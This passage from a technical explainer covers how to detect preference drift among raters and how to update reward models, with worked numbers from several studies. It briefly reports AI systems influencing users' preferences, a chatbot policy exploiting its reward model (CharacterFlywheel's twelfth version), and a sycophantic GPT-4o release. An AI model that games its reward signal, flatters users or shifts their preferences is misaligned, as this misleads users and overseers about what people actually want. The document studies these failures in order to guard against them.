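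Refitting the critics may not fix the problem, because once Bob is a believer, his new ratings will favor the same kind of output. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either can reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often permits only doing nothing. One cautious objective permits a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would find it at least as good as doing nothing.

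They define influence as a difference from how the person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. To estimate it, a developer can compare users with similar people who haven't used the system:

estimated influence = change among users − change among non-users

If the preference for concise answers rises by eight points among users and three among non-users, the estimated effect of use is five points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more plausible if the developer assigns access at random.

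*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why both groups should be measured beforehand. People talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI for such a conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. About two-thirds of the participants had chosen the AI before talking to anyone, so most of the gap came from people who no longer chose the AI after talking to a human. Without the earlier measurement, the gap could be mistaken for a large effect of talking to the AI.

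Longer exposure also affects ratings. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI that sought or avoided a personal relationship. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, while ratings of helpfulness showed no such shift. Ratings from first encounters can therefore overstate how much people will like a style later. However, participants rated a new conversation each time, so this doesn't prove that they would have judged the same response differently. Another 1,506 people, who used the AI once and returned a month later, served as a comparison group with little exposure.

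Developers might also estimate a system's influence on users' preferences before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) predicts how a recommender would change its users' preferences and penalizes unwanted shifts during training. The tests used simulated users, so it isn't clear how well the predictions would hold for real people.

As AI use spreads, people who haven't been exposed to it will become harder to find. A developer can still assign users to different versions of a policy and compare them, but this shows only the effects that differ between versions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, several effects grew from session to session by similar amounts in every experimental group, so a comparison between versions would not have detected them.

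## Updating the critics when preferences have changed

Once fresh ratings confirm that a group's preferences have really changed, the developer can update the critics in four main ways:

| Response | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain each critic on old and new ratings | New ratings and a training run for every critic | Old ratings outnumber new ones and hide the change |
| Retrain, but give old ratings less weight | The same, plus a date for every rating | The critic loses information that is still valid |
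| Keep shared reward functions and refit each rater's weights | A few comparisons per rater and very little computing | The functions can't express a new concern |
| Replace old members of the ensemble with critics for new raters | Regular recruitment | A small group may lose its members by chance |

*Controllable AI* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't repair an outdated critic. Once the critic is updated, the developer can use it immediately to choose responses in best-of-n filtering. With reinforcement learning, the policy needs another round of training before the update affects its responses.

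### Retraining on everything

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters in social conversations. Its developers repeatedly retrained their critic on all the ratings they had so far. The table shows how accurately each critic predicted four batches of ratings from late 2024:

| Critic trained on ratings up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
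|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every critic did badly on the next batch, more likely because it contained new topics or new kinds of responses than because preferences had changed rapidly. The December critic predicted the September ratings as well as it predicted the December ones. If raters had reversed their preferences on similar pairs, a critic that isn't given the date could not have predicted both. If new topics or responses are the cause, the old ratings are still worth keeping. The developers credit their success partly to keeping the rating instructions nearly constant.

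Retraining on everything works less well when people have changed their minds. Suppose a group preferred the more concise answer 70% of the time for 24 months and has done so 50% of the time for the last three. With equal numbers of ratings each month, a critic trained on all of them learns a preference of 67.8%. Giving each month's ratings less weight than the next month's brings the figure closer to 50%, but leaves less data to learn from:

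| Weight kept per month of age | Preference the critic learns | Equivalent months of equally weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.8% | 27 |
| 95% | 66.2% | 23 |
| 80% | 60.2% | 9 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 3 |

### Giving old ratings less weight

Non-stationary direct preference optimization, the method that Son and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this idea to the training loss:

loss = sum over comparisons of γ^(age) × ordinary loss

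Here age is the number of periods since the latest ratings, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Son and colleagues first write the loss for a critic, then derive a version that trains the policy directly.

They also bound the regret, which is the average reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best policy for current preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

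regret ≤ d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where d is the number of features, B is the total distance that preferences have moved, and n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard guarantees for fixed preferences need only four times as many. Even that assumes B stays the same. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse as the dataset gets longer. The proof covers policies that are linear in fixed features and requires ratings from every period.

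The bound uses γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T)), where T is the number of periods, so the developer has to know roughly how much preferences have moved. In one simulation, preferences with eight features rotated by a quarter turn partway through 100 periods, which makes B about 3.1 and γ about 0.94. Accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value hardly mattered. A sliding window, which drops old ratings completely, did about as well if it covered only the periods since the change, but its accuracy depended more on the window's length than accuracy had depended on γ.

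Son and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. When simulated opinions drifted from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, discounting gave accuracies above 60%, compared with around 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped. When the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's, discounting gained as much as 20 points. But it made little difference unless more than about 70% of the pairs had changed, and few real groups would change that much.

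In another set of tests, they calculated γ from the known date of the change. A developer would have to estimate that date from the monitoring records. Discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same, at least with 10,000 comparisons. It would probably do more harm for a small group with few ratings.

### When only some users change

A single discount factor treats everyone's old ratings as equally out of date. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue that most changes are partial. For example, someone who starts to prefer longer answers still wants them to be accurate. Their method chooses one of several responses for a user, receives only that user's rating of the chosen response, and is designed to discard only the learned preferences that no longer hold.

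The method predicts a rating for each response, along with how uncertain the prediction is. It also keeps a running average of its recent errors for each user, in which the latest error gets 70% of the weight. It then picks the response with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × user's recent error × uncertainty

Suppose response A has a predicted rating of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and response B has 0.62 and 0.30. If the recent prediction error for the user is 0.05, A scores higher, 0.71 to 0.68. If the next prediction is wrong by 0.6, the recent error rises to 0.435 and B scores higher, 1.14 to 0.79, so the method starts to explore. Each rating normally reduces the uncertainty about similar responses, but after an unusually large error PEARL raises it again for responses like the one it got wrong.

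Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on conversations from PRISM, simulating drift by inverting the ratings of some users. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data:

| Method | 25% of users changed | 50% changed | 75% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| PEARL without restoring uncertainty | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Updated model, always picks the highest prediction | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
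| Frozen model | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When the preferences of 50% or 75% of users changed, most of the gain came from updating the model at all. At 75%, the frozen model did worse than random choice. When no one's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the model that always picked the highest prediction scored 0.684, so exploring lowered the score by only 0.003.

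The results after one pass are more informative than those after ten, because real users don't repeat the same conversations ten times. After one pass, always picking the highest prediction beat PEARL by 1.3 points when 25% of users' preferences had changed. The two methods were about equal at 50%, and PEARL led by 4.7 points at 75%. The simpler method may therefore be better for a long time when few users' preferences have changed.

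The experiment also doesn't test the main argument for selective forgetting. Inverting someone's ratings reverses all their tastes at once, so no user changed in just one respect. Sliding windows did poorly, with a best score of 0.560, but the longest window held only 1,000 ratings for 1,500 users, an average of less than one each. A longer window might have done much better.

PEARL can't distinguish a changed preference from a careless click either, since both produce a large error. In the experiments, it restored uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. That is tolerable when the only effect is that a user sees a different response, but one surprising rating should not be enough to retrain a critic. For group critics, it is safer to discount old ratings only for the groups and topics where repeated ratings show a change.

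Some exploration is still useful after an update, because a system that only shows people what they used to like gets few chances to learn that they now like something else. In *PREFER* (2026), a simulated reader of product reviews gradually shifted interest from one aspect of the products to another. Both learning methods adapted with a delay, but the one that chose its material partly at random recovered better.

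### Adapting a critic from a few examples

A critic can also adapt without retraining if its input includes a person's recent comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* trains a transformer to do this by predicting a rater's next choice from several earlier ones.

The paper proves that a simplified, one-layer transformer can fail for some new raters even with unlimited examples. The model averages the feature differences between the responses, counting each as positive or negative depending on which response the rater chose, and then applies a fixed linear formula to the average. But the average doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. If the responses differ by one unit in a single feature, a rater who gives that feature a weight of 1 produces an average of 0.46 and a rater who gives it a weight of 4 produces 0.96, only about twice as much.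 A linear formula that is right for one of these raters is therefore wrong for the other.

The paper's claim that adaptation from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible" is too strong, because the proof applies only to this architecture. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression can recover the rater's weights from enough choices.

The proposed remedy is to record how long raters take to choose, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice (coded +1 or −1) divided by the average response time is proportional to the gap between the two options' scores. The researchers tested this on 42 people choosing between foods, treating some participants as a new type of rater. Using response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on the new type from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples, but only from 58.1% to 60.5%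 with four.

Response times are harder to interpret for AI answers, because long responses take longer to read and raters get interrupted. The researchers acknowledge that reliable times may be difficult to collect.

Outdated examples can also be a problem. In the benchmark that Li and colleagues built alongside their 13-week study of everyday preferences, 25 language models had to infer users' current preferences from long histories. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones, by 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A developer who adapts critics this way should remove examples that later ratings contradict rather than rely on the model to ignore them.

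### Fixed reward functions and a changing jury

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, from May 2026, combines new rater weights with replacement of old ensemble members. It starts from the low-rank critics described earlier, in which every rater has a set of weights over a few shared reward functions. The procedure is:

1. Learn the shared functions once from a large dataset, then keep them fixed.
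2. In each period, recruit new raters and have them answer a small selection of the original questions.
3. Fit each new rater's weights by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights so that they stay finite even if the rater's choices are perfectly consistent.
4. Add the new critics to a jury, and remove those whose raters joined too many periods ago.
5. For each prompt, have the policy write several responses. Every critic on the jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

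Because the jury filters responses, the developer doesn't have to retrain the policy. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, so that near-duplicate responses don't split the vote.

To test the idea, Freedman simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each rater had a weight for each of six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the weights by hand, giving most 16th-century raters a strong concern for authority and purity and most 21st-century raters a strong concern for care and equality. Juries of 30 then chose among responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

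Juries from a single century picked the same winner under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, compared with one of three for juries drawn equally from all three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, the mixed juries picked the 16th-century favorite under instant runoff and plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and the 20th-century favorite under Borda and Copeland. Freedman suggests that the voting rule matters more when jurors are diverse. That may be true, but the 20th-century jurors disagreed with one another nearly as much as the mixed ones did, and all four rules still produced the same winner for them on every question.

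The mixed juries' usual winner was never the 21st-century favorite, on any question or under any rule. Adding new raters while keeping all the old ones can leave current preferences outvoted. This result comes from invented raters and only three questions, but it shows why Freedman proposes a sliding window that removes old jurors.

### How long to keep a juror

Let ω be the number of periods that a juror stays, and let δ be the most that the population's preferences can move in one period. Freedman proves that

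distance between jury and population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The distance is how far the jurors' preferences would have to shift, on average, to match the population's. It uses only the direction of each rater's weights, so exactly opposite preferences are 2 apart. Estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights to limited data, and sampling error from having a limited number of jurors. The last term measures how outdated the jury is. Jurors who joined j periods ago come from a population at most jδ away from the current one, and the average of 0, δ, 2δ, ..., (ω − 1)δ is (ω − 1)δ/2.

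A longer window reduces sampling error but makes the jury more outdated. Suppose that δ is 0.02, that 50 raters join in each period, and that the sampling error is (50ω)^(−1/5). Leaving out estimation error, which doesn't depend systematically on the window, the bound is:

| Periods in the window | Sampling error | Outdatedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.020 | 0.387 |
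| 6 | 0.320 | 0.050 | 0.370 |
| 12 | 0.278 | 0.110 | 0.388 |
| 24 | 0.242 | 0.230 | 0.472 |

The best window is about six periods, though anything from four to nine is nearly as good. If preferences moved twice as fast, the best window would be three or four. Doubling the number of raters cuts the sampling error by only 13%. The exponent of −1/5 is close to the theoretical value for six reward functions, but the missing constant could be large, so the example illustrates the tradeoff but doesn't estimate the actual error.

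A short window may leave out small groups. If a group makes up 4% of the population, there is a 13% chance that none of its members will be among 50 randomly chosen raters. Recruiting a fixed number from each group prevents this. The developer should also ask some former jurors to rate again, because the bound does not distinguish a change in who is rating from a change in what people prefer.

Refitted weights can't represent a concern that none of the fixed functions rewards, and the bound doesn't count this as an error. Raters also can't reveal a new view on a subject that no question covers. Freedman chose topics on which views were likely to differ between centuries, but nobody can be as confident about which views will change in the future, so each round should include some new questions. If the refitted critics predict the answers poorly, the developer can train an additional reward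 function on the new ratings, and retrain all the reward functions if that isn't enough.

### Whether to follow a change

A developer who can update the critics doesn't always have a good reason to. Freedman argues for updating by imagining that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field, had built an AI aligned with the values of the time. If people had relied on that system as heavily as they now rely on language models, it would have held back later moral progress. This is value lock-in, in which a system keeps promoting old values and makes it harder for people to move beyond them.

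Lock-in can also happen to one person. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Updating the critics doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn the reinforced beliefs from new data. It argues that this loop reduces the diversity of opinion and can entrench false beliefs. Repeatedly refitting critics on heavy users' ratings could speed up the loop, so some ratings should come from people who have rarely used the system.

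Updating the critics every time ratings change is also dangerous. The new ratings may reflect noise, fatigue or manipulation, and, as in the kidney-allocation study, it may be impossible to identify the cause from choices alone. A mistaken update can also affect later ones, because raters judge the new policy's responses in the next round.

When ratings contain ordinary noise, a partial update is often better than updating fully or not at all. Suppose a group's preference for concise answers appears to have risen by eight points, with a standard error of three, and real changes in the past have typically been about four points. A standard statistical estimate then moves 4² / (4² + 3²) = 64% of the way, or about five points. If the next round shows the same rise, the estimate moves further. Partial updates don't protect against manipulation or fatigue, which can push many ratings in the same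 direction.

Even when the ratings are accurate, it can be unclear which preferences should count. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story around such a case can reverse people's intuitions about it, even when the mathematics stays the same. No statistical test on the ratings can therefore settle which preferences should count.

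A developer can require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A change in preferred length or tone is easy to reverse, so one confirmed round of ratings may be enough. For contested moral questions, it makes sense to wait for several rounds, ask raters for their reasons, and have people outside the development team review the decision. A preference for answers that flatter users or endanger others shouldn't change the policy just because it has become popular.

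### Accepting and reversing an update

Before adopting an updated critic, the developer should check four things:

1. The new critic predicts fresh ratings from independently recruited group members better than the old one does.
2. It is no worse, beyond a margin fixed in advance, for groups and topics that haven't changed.
3. People prefer the responses it leads to, including responses from a policy trained on it.
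4. The resulting system still passes separate tests for safety and factual accuracy.

The first check may need few ratings, because only pairs that the two critics order differently can show which critic is better. Suppose they differ on 15% of pairs and the new critic is right on 60% of those, which makes it three percentage points more accurate overall. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 194 independent ratings if the developer samples only the disputed pairs, but nearly 1,300 if it samples from all pairs.

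The third check matters because a policy can exploit an accurate critic, as the twelfth version of the chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel* did. Its responses scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time under a critic trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time under one trained on internal conversations. In a test with real users, usage per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the first critic, and they now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two critics, as a warning. The 65% limit rests mainly on this one failure, so other developers should set their own.

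They test each new version for a week, typically on 10% of users, with another 10% as a control group. This gradual release limits the damage from a bad update, but engagement is a poor measure of whether people are getting what they want. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o also looked good in its tests with users. A better trial would include direct comparisons by each rater group and follow some users for longer than a week.

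The developer should write down the conditions for reversal before release, when there is less temptation to explain away bad results. Good reasons to reverse an update include:

- People in any group prefer the old policy's responses by more than a set margin.
- The critics' scores rise while people's ratings don't.
- An investigation finds that poisoned accounts, tired raters or changed instructions produced the apparent shift.
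- The same raters return to their earlier answers in the next round.

The margin should allow for chance. With 1,000 independent comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. If an update makes no difference, a rule that reverses updates whenever the win rate is below 50% will reverse it about half the time. A limit of 47% reduces that to about 3%. For serious safety failures, the developer shouldn't wait for a statistical test.

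To be able to reverse an update, the developer has to keep the old critics, their weights and scaling constants, the list of jurors, and the old policy. Restoring only the critics won't undo what the policy has already learned from the new ones. The developer also has to remove any bad ratings from the dataset, or the next refit will bring the problem back. If the update has already changed what users want, restoring the old system won't restore their old preferences, which is a strong reason to try the update on a small share of users first.
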